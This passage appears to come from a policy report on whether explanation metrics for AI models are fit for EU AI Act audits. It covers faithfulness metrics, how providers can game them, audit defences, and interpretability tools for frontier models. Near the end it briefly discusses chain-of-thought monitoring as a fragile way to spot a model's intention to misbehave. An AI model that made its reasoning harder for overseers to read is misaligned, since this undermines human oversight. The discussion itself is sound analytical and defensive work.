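The most encouraging results come from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods, using four models and eight document collections. The models sorted documents into types, labelled the words on forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. For each kind of input, the team chose the baseline that harmed the model's performance least and used it for every metric that needed one. Five faithfulness metrics, including forms of deletion, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, ranked the methods in much the same order. A sixth correlated with them at roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

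This suggests that some of the disagreement in earlier studies came from differences in settings. But the agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because the metrics are all variants of one experiment that replaces some features and observes the output. They also used the same baselines as the explanation methods. Occlusion, the method with the best overall results, replaces parts of the input with a baseline and records how far the output falls. It may have done well partly because the metrics repeat its procedure.

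Two other faithfulness metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance. Even the smallest reversal makes an explanation fail, so nearly all of them did. Such a test would be useless in a standard because it barely distinguishes between explanations. Stassin and colleagues had the same problem and replaced the yes-or-no result with a percentage. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to most of the methods.

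### Can the metrics recognise a damaged explanation?

When two metrics conflict, measuring their agreement cannot show which is better. Selbæk and Hammer therefore created pairs of explanations in which one was known to be better. They damaged explanations of models trained on 13 real tabular datasets and checked how often each metric rated the intact version as better, which guessing would do 50% of the time. They either added random noise or shuffled each feature's effects, so that a low debt might get the effect that belonged to a high one.

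They included their own metric, the rebuilding score, which adds up the effects given in an explanation and measures how well the total reproduces the model's predictions for new cases. The table also shows how closely each established metric agreed with the rebuilding score when ranking four explanation methods for the same model.

| Metric | Rank correlation with the rebuilding score | Preferred intact to noisy | Preferred intact to shuffled |
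|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding score | n/a | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.04 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 0.01 | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 0.00 | 33.3% | 28.3% |

The sparseness and complexity metrics usually gave a better score to the damaged explanation. Noise tends to inflate the effect of one feature at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Concentration may still be desirable in a letter to an applicant, but a provider that presented a good sparseness score as evidence of faithfulness would mislead its readers.

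Maximum sensitivity detected nearly all the damage, even though it barely correlated with the rebuilding score. This is probably because both kinds of damage make an explanation change erratically as the input changes. The metric would not detect an explanation that is wrong but smooth, such as the constant table. The test's design also favours some metrics, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge. They damaged curves showing each feature's effect, and three of the six metrics use attributions derived from those curves.

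The correlations change when the comparison spans different models and datasets. The rebuilding score's correlation with infidelity falls from 0.43 to 0.12, while its correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric rises from 0.45 to 0.63. An engineer choosing an explanation method for one model needs to compare scores within that model, but applying one pass mark to all lenders means comparing scores across models. A metric that works for the engineer could therefore be unsuitable for the standard.

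### Which disagreements could a standard settle?

Differences in settings are the easiest to remove, because a written test method can fix them in advance. But the committee's choice of settings would also favor either A or B. For example, A would pass more easily than B if the baseline were zero, but less easily if it were the average applicant. Fixed settings make a score reproducible, but the committee would still have to show that they are the right ones.

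A test method could also manage random variation by specifying how many groups of features to sample for faithfulness correlation and requiring the laboratory to report the remaining uncertainty. But more sampling would not remove the inconsistency that Tomsett and colleagues found between photographs. Their highest alpha, 0.48, came from a deletion test that filled every removed pixel with the same average colour, so repeating the test would have given the same results. Each attribution method may explain some photographs better than others, or the metric may be at fault, and nobody can tell which without a correct explanation to compare against.

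Other disagreements would remain even if every laboratory used the same settings and unlimited samples. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in a common mathematical form that separates which comparisons a tester makes, which result favours the explanation and how the tester combines the results. They conclude that the metrics test different claims. For example, if a table explaining a refusal gives debt 9 points, a reader could take it to mean that the estimate would be 9 points lower without the debt, that debt matters more than the features below it, or that debt is among the main reasons for the refusal. Each reading needs a different test, and the table doesn't show which reading is right.

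The same paper gives an example of how this could affect a refusal letter with room for two reasons. An applicant has a short credit history, uses most of their available credit, has missed payments and has made many recent credit enquiries. The short history and heavy credit use together raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. The missed payments add 3 and the enquiries add 2.5.

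Suppose the tester uses an approved applicant's values as the baseline. Comprehensiveness (the drop after removing the stated reasons) and sufficiency (the drop after keeping only those reasons) then give these results for three possible letters:

| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
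| Missed payments and short history | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history and heavy credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The letter that ranks first on comprehensiveness ranks last on sufficiency, although both columns use the same model, applicant and baseline, and involve no sampling. The rankings differ because the joint effect requires both the short history and the heavy credit use. Replacing the short history removes the whole effect, so it looks important on comprehensiveness, but keeping it without the heavy credit use preserves none of the effect, so it looks useless on sufficiency.

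Saifullah and colleagues found that sufficiency and deletion-type metrics mostly agreed, so it is unclear how common such reversals are. Their finding can be consistent with the example, because it concerns rankings of explanation methods over many documents, while the example concerns one applicant and a model with a strong joint effect. A committee might reasonably accept either metric for comparing methods and still find that the two metrics conflict over individual refusals, which are the cases that applicants contest.

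Joint effects also make it harder to set a pass mark. An additive explanation gives each feature one number and sums them, so it cannot fully describe a model in which two features matter only in combination. Selbæk and Hammer point out that even the best additive explanation may therefore score low because of the model's structure. They estimate how much of a model's behaviour such explanations can capture, but the estimate is a true ceiling only if the features are independent. On their real datasets, 48% of the results for three of the four explanation methods exceeded the estimate. A standard could not safely use it to excuse low scores in lending, where income, debt and age are related.

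### Do better scores help people?

A faithfulness score would be good evidence that staff can interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, if loan officers given higher-scoring tables caught more bad refusals. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on computed metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. But they call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether explanations help, and cite earlier research showing that faithful explanations are not necessarily plausible, or plausible ones faithful.

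Explanations can even make oversight worse. According to research that Dembinsky and colleagues cite, people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. A loan officer might therefore accept more bad refusals after the supplier adds an explanatory table, even a faithful one, and this would not change the table's faithfulness score.

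Asking officers whether they like the tables cannot replace a metric, though, because people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background. People also have trouble telling a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If postcode appears at the top of the table, the officer cannot tell by looking whether the model relies on postcode or the explanation method made a mistake. A reliable faithfulness score would indicate whether to investigate the model or distrust the table.

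In Yeh and colleagues' experiment with pictures and captions, people did much better with the explanation that minimised infidelity, which links the metric directly to human performance. Yet infidelity gave shuffled explanations better scores in Selbæk and Hammer's test and failed to separate most of the methods in the study of documents. The results may differ because Yeh and colleagues matched their perturbations to the participants' task, while both later studies used general-purpose noise.

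The experiment is a good argument for designing a metric around a particular task, but a poor basis for a pass mark. It compared the best possible explanation on one metric with three others, but did not establish how people would do with a slightly worse explanation, so a committee could not use it to choose between a limit of 0.6 and one of 0.8.

The rebuilding score comes closer to what a loan officer does, because it tests whether someone could use an explanation to predict the model's output. But Selbæk and Hammer say it measures something narrower than understanding. An explanation that spread its information across forty features could get a high score and still be useless to a person.

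Their results also show that a large difference in score can matter little in practice. SHAP got a rebuilding score of 0.80 against the model's own predictions, and LIME, another popular explanation method, got 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. The gap was much smaller when Selbæk and Hammer used the same explanations to predict actual outcomes, with SHAP reaching 0.895 and LIME 0.845 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of LIME's low rebuilding score came from effects that were too small overall, and rescaling them raised it to 0.76. A pass mark of 0.7 would therefore have failed LIME before the rescaling and passed it afterwards, although the direction and relative importance of its reasons may have changed very little.

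Methods that score well can also give conflicting explanations of the same model. In the study by Saifullah and colleagues, occlusion, attention weights and integrated gradients did best across all the criteria. For one collection of scanned documents, attention weights indicated that a model relied heavily on the image of the page, which supplied up to 80% of the most important features, while integrated gradients pointed mainly to the text. Someone using these two methods to find out whether the model read the words or just recognised the layout would have got opposite answers.

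A trial could justify a pass mark by giving comparable groups of loan officers different tables explaining the same set of refusals, some of which were wrong. The tables would have the same length and layout but different faithfulness scores. If officers with higher-scoring tables caught more of the wrong refusals, the trial would show that the metric was useful and where improvement began to level off. If they did not, a threshold of 0.7 would be no better justified than one of 0.5.

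### Matching the metric to its purpose

One could reply that disagreement between metrics is harmless as long as each has a stated purpose. Ranking helmets by weight may give a different order from ranking them by shock absorption, but that doesn't make either measurement faulty. Stability, faithfulness and conciseness are also different qualities, and a provider could report them separately.

The reply works for those three qualities, but not for a metric that fails to measure what it is meant to measure. Infidelity is meant to measure faithfulness, so it fails when it scores a shuffled explanation better than an intact one. The reply also does not settle which faithfulness metric to use when two conflict.

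In a more developed version, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from what the explanation claims, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. They test the idea on American credit refusals. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under the official commentary, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

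The test case is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. In the researchers' example, the reference applicant is comfortably creditworthy, with a favourable value on every factor.

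An applicant reads the notice to learn what kept them from being approved, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. One example in the official commentary supports this choice by using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants, so a lender could follow the rules with either. Neither example uses an applicant with no debt, which at least counts against the zero baseline that favoured explanation A.

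The purpose gives less guidance on how to divide joint effects. For the applicant with four problems, the Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect of 4 equally between the short history and the heavy credit use. Each gets 2, so the notice lists the missed payments (3) and the enquiries (2.5) instead. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

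Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a penalty if the applicant has either a short history or heavy credit use, and this applicant has both. Changing either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so the rule would give neither factor any weight, even though together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that we can tell from the purpose of the notice what a good rule must take into account, but not exactly what the rule should be.

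European standard-setters would have less guidance, because the AI Act has no examples of reference applicants like the American ones and its explanations serve several readers. An applicant contesting a refusal needs to find the credit-use error. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model may care more about whether the missed payments and enquiries would justify the refusal on their own. In this case comprehensiveness suits the applicant better and sufficiency suits the officer, so a supplier that gave both the same two reasons could pass one test and fail the other.

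## Can a provider score well without explaining well?

A researcher calculates a deletion score to find out which of two explanation methods works better, but a provider whose software has to pass an assessment also wants a good score, and may find easier ways to get one than explaining better. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Goodhart's law applies wherever a score can improve without the quality it is meant to measure, as regulators in other industries have found. Explanation metrics are especially vulnerable because no later outcome will expose an unfaithful explanation the way unpaid loans eventually expose an overstated accuracy figure for a credit model.

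### Picking from defensible settings

A supplier can benefit from this without being dishonest. Suppose the pass mark for the deletion test on the two-input loan model is 4, and lower scores are better. Explanation A scores 3.25 with a baseline of zero and 5.5 with the average applicant as the baseline. An engineer who tried both might sincerely conclude that the average applicant was a poor baseline and report only the score of 3.25.

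Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied how much such choices can change the results. They scored three attribution methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a version of the deletion test. Replacing pixels with random noise and blurring them are both common in the literature, but they produced different winners:

| Attribution method | Score with random noise (lower is better) | Score with blurring (lower is better) |
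|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then considered 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice. Choosing the best combination for each method lowered its score by 66% to 82%, depending on the method and the image collection. Some of that fall probably comes from how the score is calculated. The scores are far above 1, which suggests that the area grows with the number of steps, so removing twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve the area.

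Each of those comparisons used the same settings for all three methods, so arithmetic cannot explain the changes in ranking. On a collection of chest X-rays, each method came first under some combination of settings. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, saliency stayed first even when Wickstrøm and colleagues looked for settings that favoured the other two methods.

If an unfaithful explanation had a 10% chance of passing under any one combination of settings, and the results were independent, it would have an 85% chance of passing under at least one of the 18. Real settings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a supplier that reports only its best result still has a better chance of passing than the pass mark implies.

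### Building explanations for the metric

A provider can also design its explanations to do well on the test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) left an image classifier unchanged and trained a separate neural network to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion scores. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the network ranks highest and replaces the rest. It then adjusts the network to raise the probability that the classifier still assigns to its original answer. Averaged over all values of k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve.

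A test of the Ra-NEM method used four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across all four classifiers. The next best method worked on only three of the classifiers and averaged 0.455 on them, compared with 0.490 for Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other, VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and the best method scored 0.532.

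Ra-NEM's high score does show that the classifier's output depends heavily on the pixels that Ra-NEM ranks highest. If a standard required nothing more of an explanation, suppliers would be right to optimise for the score. Møller and colleagues defend their approach on the assumption that this kind of faithfulness is desirable. But the score is weaker evidence of anything else. If designers train a method for the deletion test, a good score mainly confirms that the training worked, whereas a good score for a method designed on other principles gives some support to those principles.

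Other tests therefore matter more, and Ra-NEM did well on several of them. It was the most stable method on average. The correlation between its attributions for the trained and scrambled classifiers averaged 0.051, close to the ideal of zero. It had also evidently learned more than the quirks of one baseline, since a version trained only with random noise scored 0.465 on one classifier in a test that used blank and blurred pixels, almost matching the 0.468 of the version trained on all three.

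These results are less reassuring for someone who wants a loan table. Møller and colleagues say that only the order of Ra-NEM's attributions is meaningful, and they concentrated on metrics that test order. But when a loan table gives debt 9 points, the number also represents how much debt mattered. The researchers also found photographs on which Ra-NEM did poorly, perhaps because it predicts an explanation without testing it on the classifier. An applicant could therefore receive a bad explanation from a method with an excellent average score.

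The problem extends beyond insertion and deletion. Yeh and colleagues proved that the choice of perturbations determines which method gets the best infidelity score. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a broad family of metrics that compare an explanation's predictions with the model's output on altered inputs. For any metric in this family, someone can define an explanation method that gets the best possible score by construction.

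### When the two sides want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the law often requires explanations where good faith is unlikely. They contrast cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, with adversarial ones, in which those giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. In one of their examples, a bank that refuses a loan has little incentive to reveal a weakness, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. Their criticism concerns "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate algorithm computes after the decision, as with the loan table.

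The conflict matters more when a decision has no single correct explanation for an examiner to ask for. Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision, and that every explanation method relies on choices nobody can prove right. In one of their experiments, four methods gave very different explanations of the same prediction about the same person. In another, using German credit data with 20 features, they found for each individual more than 100 changes that would have reversed the decision. A bank could choose whichever explanation suited it and defend the choice. Researchers have also shown that a provider can make explanations misrepresent a model.

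Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner. Checking whether explanations match the model requires permission to query the model, and an examiner with that permission can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. They conclude that the examiner should ignore the explanations and test the model.

This is good advice for finding out whether a model discriminates, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation meets a legal duty to explain. Bordt and colleagues were writing about a draft of the AI Act, and Article 86 of the final version gives applicants a right to an explanation. To judge whether the bank has respected that right, an authority has to look at what the applicant received. Some explanations can be unacceptable even though there is no single correct one, and Bordt and colleagues accept that sanity checks can rule out unreasonable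 methods.

The strength of the conflict also depends on who receives the explanation. A bank that buys loan software wants its officers to catch costly mistakes, so the supplier has a commercial reason to make the tables it provides under Articles 13 and 14 useful. The interests of the bank and the applicant differ much more, but conformity assessment does not cover the explanation that the bank gives the applicant. But even a supplier that wants to help its customers wants to pass the assessment, so an assessor cannot rely on the supplier's goodwill.

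*XAudit* (2022) partly answers the claim that examiners have no use for explanations. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst-case results were much less encouraging. But the analysis leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and those are what worry Bordt and colleagues.

### Recomputing the score and fixing the settings

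One defence is for auditors to recompute the scores on cases they choose themselves, which would expose false figures and samples chosen to raise the score. This need not take much computing. With twelve features, a deletion test takes 13 runs of the model per applicant, or 13,000 runs for 1,000 applicants. However, recomputing would not catch an explanation built to do well on the deletion test, because the auditor would get the same excellent score as the supplier.

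Checking the explanations themselves can take far more work. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses an auditor who collects a model's decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. The number of queries required can be "potentially exorbitant", particularly when the model has many features. It also depends heavily on how local the explanations are. If each one applies only to a small group of very similar applicants, the auditor may need an enormous sample to find two applicants whose explanations can be compared.

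Fixing the settings before testing prevents a supplier from reporting the best of 18 results. Someone other than the supplier has to choose them, because an outsider cannot tell what the supplier tried beforehand. But fixed settings will suit some systems badly. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out, for instance, that replacing pixels with black may barely affect a classifier whose images already have black backgrounds.

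One proposal is to rank the explanation methods under every acceptable combination of settings and average the ranks. In a test on handwritten digits, saliency had the best score with random noise but the worst average rank. Averaging leaves a provider little to gain from picking a favourable combination, but it requires many more calculations, and experts still have to agree on which combinations are acceptable. Ranks also only compare methods with each other, so the best of three poor methods would still come first. An assessor could not use ranks to decide whether a provider's explanations were good enough.

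Fixing the settings also makes it easier to tailor explanations to the metric, because a supplier that knows the baseline and step size knows exactly what to optimise.

### Hidden test cases and a frozen model

Auditors can withhold the test cases so that a provider cannot prepare for them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) presents a way to do this for fairness audits. The provider records its model's answers to a large set of cases, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve some of those answers without revealing which ones. To detect tampering, the auditor must already know the model's real answers to some cases.

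In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, the provider had to answer twice as many cases as the auditor used, and the auditor was often about twice as likely to detect tampering as in an ordinary audit. On one dataset, where the smallest group made up only about 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 known answers. They did not apply the technique to explanations, which would probably take more work because a full table is harder to compute and store than a yes-or-no decision.

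Hidden test data would not have affected Ra-NEM's score, because Møller and colleagues already tested it on photographs they had not used for training. To find out whether an explanation does well on more than one test, an auditor would have to hide the metric as well as the test data. Hiding the metric is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which calls for testing against metrics defined in advance, and with published standards that tell companies how to comply.

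Another defence is to make the provider commit to one version of its model. This prevents it from selling a different model from the one that passed the test, whether deliberately or by accident. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. For explanation metrics, the commitment would also have to cover the explanation software and its settings. The provider would need a new test after each relevant update, which could be expensive for a lender that often retrains its model. Cryptographic proofs can help outsiders verify claims about a model without seeing it, but they usually require the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power.

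A commitment also comes too late to affect how the provider chose the model. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, show that an analyst can search among models of similar accuracy for one with the desired explanation. If that explanation is entirely faithful to the chosen model, even a perfect faithfulness metric would give it the highest score.

### A metric designed to expose misleading explanations

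Rawal and colleagues hope to do better with a different kind of metric. Their AXE score measures whether the features named in an explanation are enough to predict the model's decisions:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for one applicant.
2. Find the real applicants who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the first applicant from its decisions for these neighbours.
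4. Repeat this for every applicant and report the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a model refuses everyone from certain postcodes. If the explanation names the postcode, the nearest neighbours will come from the same area, and the model will have refused them too. If it names late payments, the neighbours will come from all over the city, and the model may have accepted most of them, in which case the prediction will often be wrong. AXE uses only real applicants, so the score does not depend on how the model treats artificial ones.

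Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests on lending and crime data, using models they knew discriminated by sex or race. In all ten, the AXE metric scored the explanation that named the real reason above the misleading ones. They also tried two older metrics, which alter the features an explanation ranks as most or least important and measure how much the model's output changes. One failed three tests and the other failed seven.

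However, an auditor normally has no correct explanation to compare with the provider's. In these tests, the correct explanations scored at least 0.955 and the misleading ones scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Misleading explanations would have passed in eight of the ten tests with a pass mark of 0.7 and in none with a pass mark of 0.8, but 0.8 might not work elsewhere. For example, if a bank's model accepts 90% of applicants, most of an applicant's neighbours will usually be accepted applicants whatever features the explanation names, so even an explanation that names an irrelevant feature could score about 0.9.

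Like the behavioural accuracy defined by ISO/IEC, AXE can give a high score to a wrong reason that predicts decisions well. If people in the refused postcodes nearly all have low incomes, an explanation that names income could score almost as well as one that names the postcode. So far, Rawal and colleagues have tested AXE only on attributions for tabular data and against one known type of deception. The metric takes fairly little computation, but the auditor needs a good set of real records. Suppliers could also start building explanations to maximise AXE, which would make its record against misleading explanations less informative.

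### Metrics for insurers and certifiers

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) that explanation metrics can serve private governance, oversight by auditors, insurers and certification bodies, if the metrics resist manipulation. They call a metric tamper-proof if nobody can manipulate the result through its settings. AXE comes closer to this than the deletion test, since Rawal and colleagues got broadly similar results with one, three, five and nine neighbours. But providers could still optimise for a metric with no adjustable settings. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and recommend adversarial testing and regular validation, but in this position paper they call for better metrics without providing one.

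Both authors work for a company in the field, and they cite an explanation method that Sankarapu helped develop as one of the few that can handle models combining several types of data. Their commercial interest in demand for explanation tools is a reason to look for independent support for their claim. Private governance would also depend on who pays for the harm when a score is misleading. An insurer that pays for wrongful refusals has a reason to look beyond the score, while a certification body that depends on providers' fees has less reason.

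## Are metrics for frontier models ready for audits?

Deletion tests and faithfulness correlations suit models that turn a photograph or a list of input values into one number. A frontier model writes text, operates software and can work on a task for hours, so its developers instead look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, split its internal activity into features that people can label, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Each of these approaches has its own metrics. Frontier models also fall under a different part of the AI Act.

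### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties requires an explanation of an individual output. If a company builds hiring software on such a model, Articles 13 and 14 apply to the software but not to the model itself.

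Frontier models do not go through conformity assessment, so no notified body examines them before release. The Commission's AI Office supervises their providers, who can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A harmonised standard could later replace the code and would bring a presumption of conformity. The European drafts on transparency and human oversight will not serve as that standard, because the Commission's 2025 standardisation request concerns high-risk systems.

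Developers can choose most of their own methods under the Code's safety and security chapter, but their evaluations should be valid and reproducible. They describe the results in a model report to the AI Office. The report must cover changes that affect how well their safeguards work. The Code gives the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", is a promising but fragile way for overseers to spot an intention to misbehave. They wanted developers to measure and report how well this works. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the Code, this reporting goes to the AI Office. The Code sets no minimum score, so the AI Office has to judge how good a developer's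 figures are.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a neural network said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers often look for one by activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher changes the names so that this answer no longer follows, runs the model again, and copies the activity of one component from the first run into the second. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score:

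Patching score of component k = F(altered sentence, with k's original activity) − F(altered sentence)

F is a measure of the output, such as the model's probability for "Mary". If restoring one component brings "Mary" back, that component probably contributes to the answer. Lan and colleagues warn that establishing a circuit also requires every component in it to be necessary, meaning that removing any one makes the circuit behave less like the full model. The scores also depend on the experimenter's choices. Measuring F as a probability or as a logit, the raw score behind the probability, can change which components look most important, and an odd altered sentence can push the model into states it would never normally reach.

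Such choices have already caused a dispute. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour, and an auditor who had read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results directly.

### How far do circuit findings depend on the analyst?

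Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the problem on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The experiment used the Mary and John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. A circuit here is a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst must make, took all the options for each choice from published software, and fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

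A program then translated each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might put in its technical file under Annex IV. Each statement gives the part of the network where the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and whether few or many components are involved. The two statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs of analyses that produced a circuit. The last column below gives this rate when both analysts make the same choice on that row but can choose freely on the others.

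| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the signal of a removed connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for ranking the connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
| Sentence template | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of sentences | 5 | 73.1% |

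A standard that specified only the metric would therefore leave most of the disagreement, which was about which components produce the behaviour. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that many components do, mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers do.

Analysts who find different circuits could each be right, because a network may have several circuits that do the same job. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of the sentences, about as often as two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both.

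The 73.2% figure should be read with caution. One of the seven ranking objectives crashed in the published software, and more than half of the remaining 15,840 combinations produced no circuit that met the size rule. Most of these losses came from three of the four metrics, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. Circuit size also accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Randomly drawn circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, which suggests that the discovery methods find some real structure, but not reliably enough for their results to be filed.

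### A decision rule for circuit claims

Mahale offers standards bodies a rule for deciding when such a claim is stable enough to put in a technical file:

A claim is "filable" if π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement, and α is the share of disagreement the assessor will tolerate. At 20%, the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. The circuit statements reached 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, which had just two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

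The rule helps regulators because they do not have to decide which metric or threshold is correct. The provider lists the reasonable options, cites a source for each, runs them and reports how often the results agree. But the provider benefits from a short list, since fewer options leave less room for disagreement. An assessor would have to check the list for omissions, which takes much of the expertise the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

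Agreement between analyses can also be uninformative. All 2,067 of Mahale's analyses that selected 10,000 connections led to the same statement, so by themselves they would pass at any tolerance. But randomly chosen circuits of that size also led to a single statement, because a selection that large touches every component in the model. A standard that adopted the rule would need to add a comparison with random circuits, like the one in Mahale's experiment.

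Nobody knows what π* would be for a frontier model. Mahale studied one task on one small model, and calls this the limitation most likely to change the number. A planned repetition uses Pythia-160m, which is also small. If circuit findings are this sensitive on a task that researchers have studied for years, an auditor has good reason to ask the developer to run the same test before accepting a claim about a much larger network.

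### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activity at one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list:

Features: z = σ( W₁x + b₁ )

Reconstruction: x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The activity x is a long list of numbers, and z has at least as many entries, nearly all of them zero because the function σ keeps only the strongest. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that x̂ stays close to x. If this works, each entry of z corresponds to a feature a person can name, such as text about money or a request for secrecy, and an auditor could look up which features were active when a model behaved badly.

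Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers compare autoencoders with indirect metrics, mostly from a collection called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations and concluded that nobody should use two of them at their standard settings. Both rely on probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the model's activity:

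- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each class in a group, such as each profession. The tester switches off the features that matter most to one probe and checks that it suffers more than the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, trained for example on data in which every doctor is a man. The tester switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

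Chanin tested the metrics on a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, which makes it possible to calculate how well an autoencoder has recovered them. At the standard setting, which switches off ten features, TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR did better at 0.65, but a perfect autoencoder, built from the known features, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, the correlation fell to −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real language model, both scores at that setting fell as the autoencoders trained for longer.

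Another problem is that scores can change when the same autoencoder is evaluated again with a new random seed. TPP with 50 features averaged 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be more than noise. The most reliable metric, a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, averaged 0.800 and needed a difference of only 0.008. It uses 113 datasets, while the original version uses five, which suggests that adding datasets can make a test more reliable.

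Sparse probing measures how well a few features can identify a concept. Scores from the original version of the metric tracked true quality in the synthetic test, but they would still be a poor basis for a pass threshold. In one set of tasks, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a threshold below 0.99 would pass almost all of them.

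The metrics are also better at separating very different autoencoders than similar ones. In Chanin's comparisons, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for contrasting designs but 0.08 for variants of one design, so a developer could often find a metric that favoured its own variant. Chanin helped create both SAEBench and the synthetic test, and so had no obvious motive to disparage SAEBench. But the synthetic test may leave out features of real language models, and two of the six evaluations could not run on it because they need natural language.

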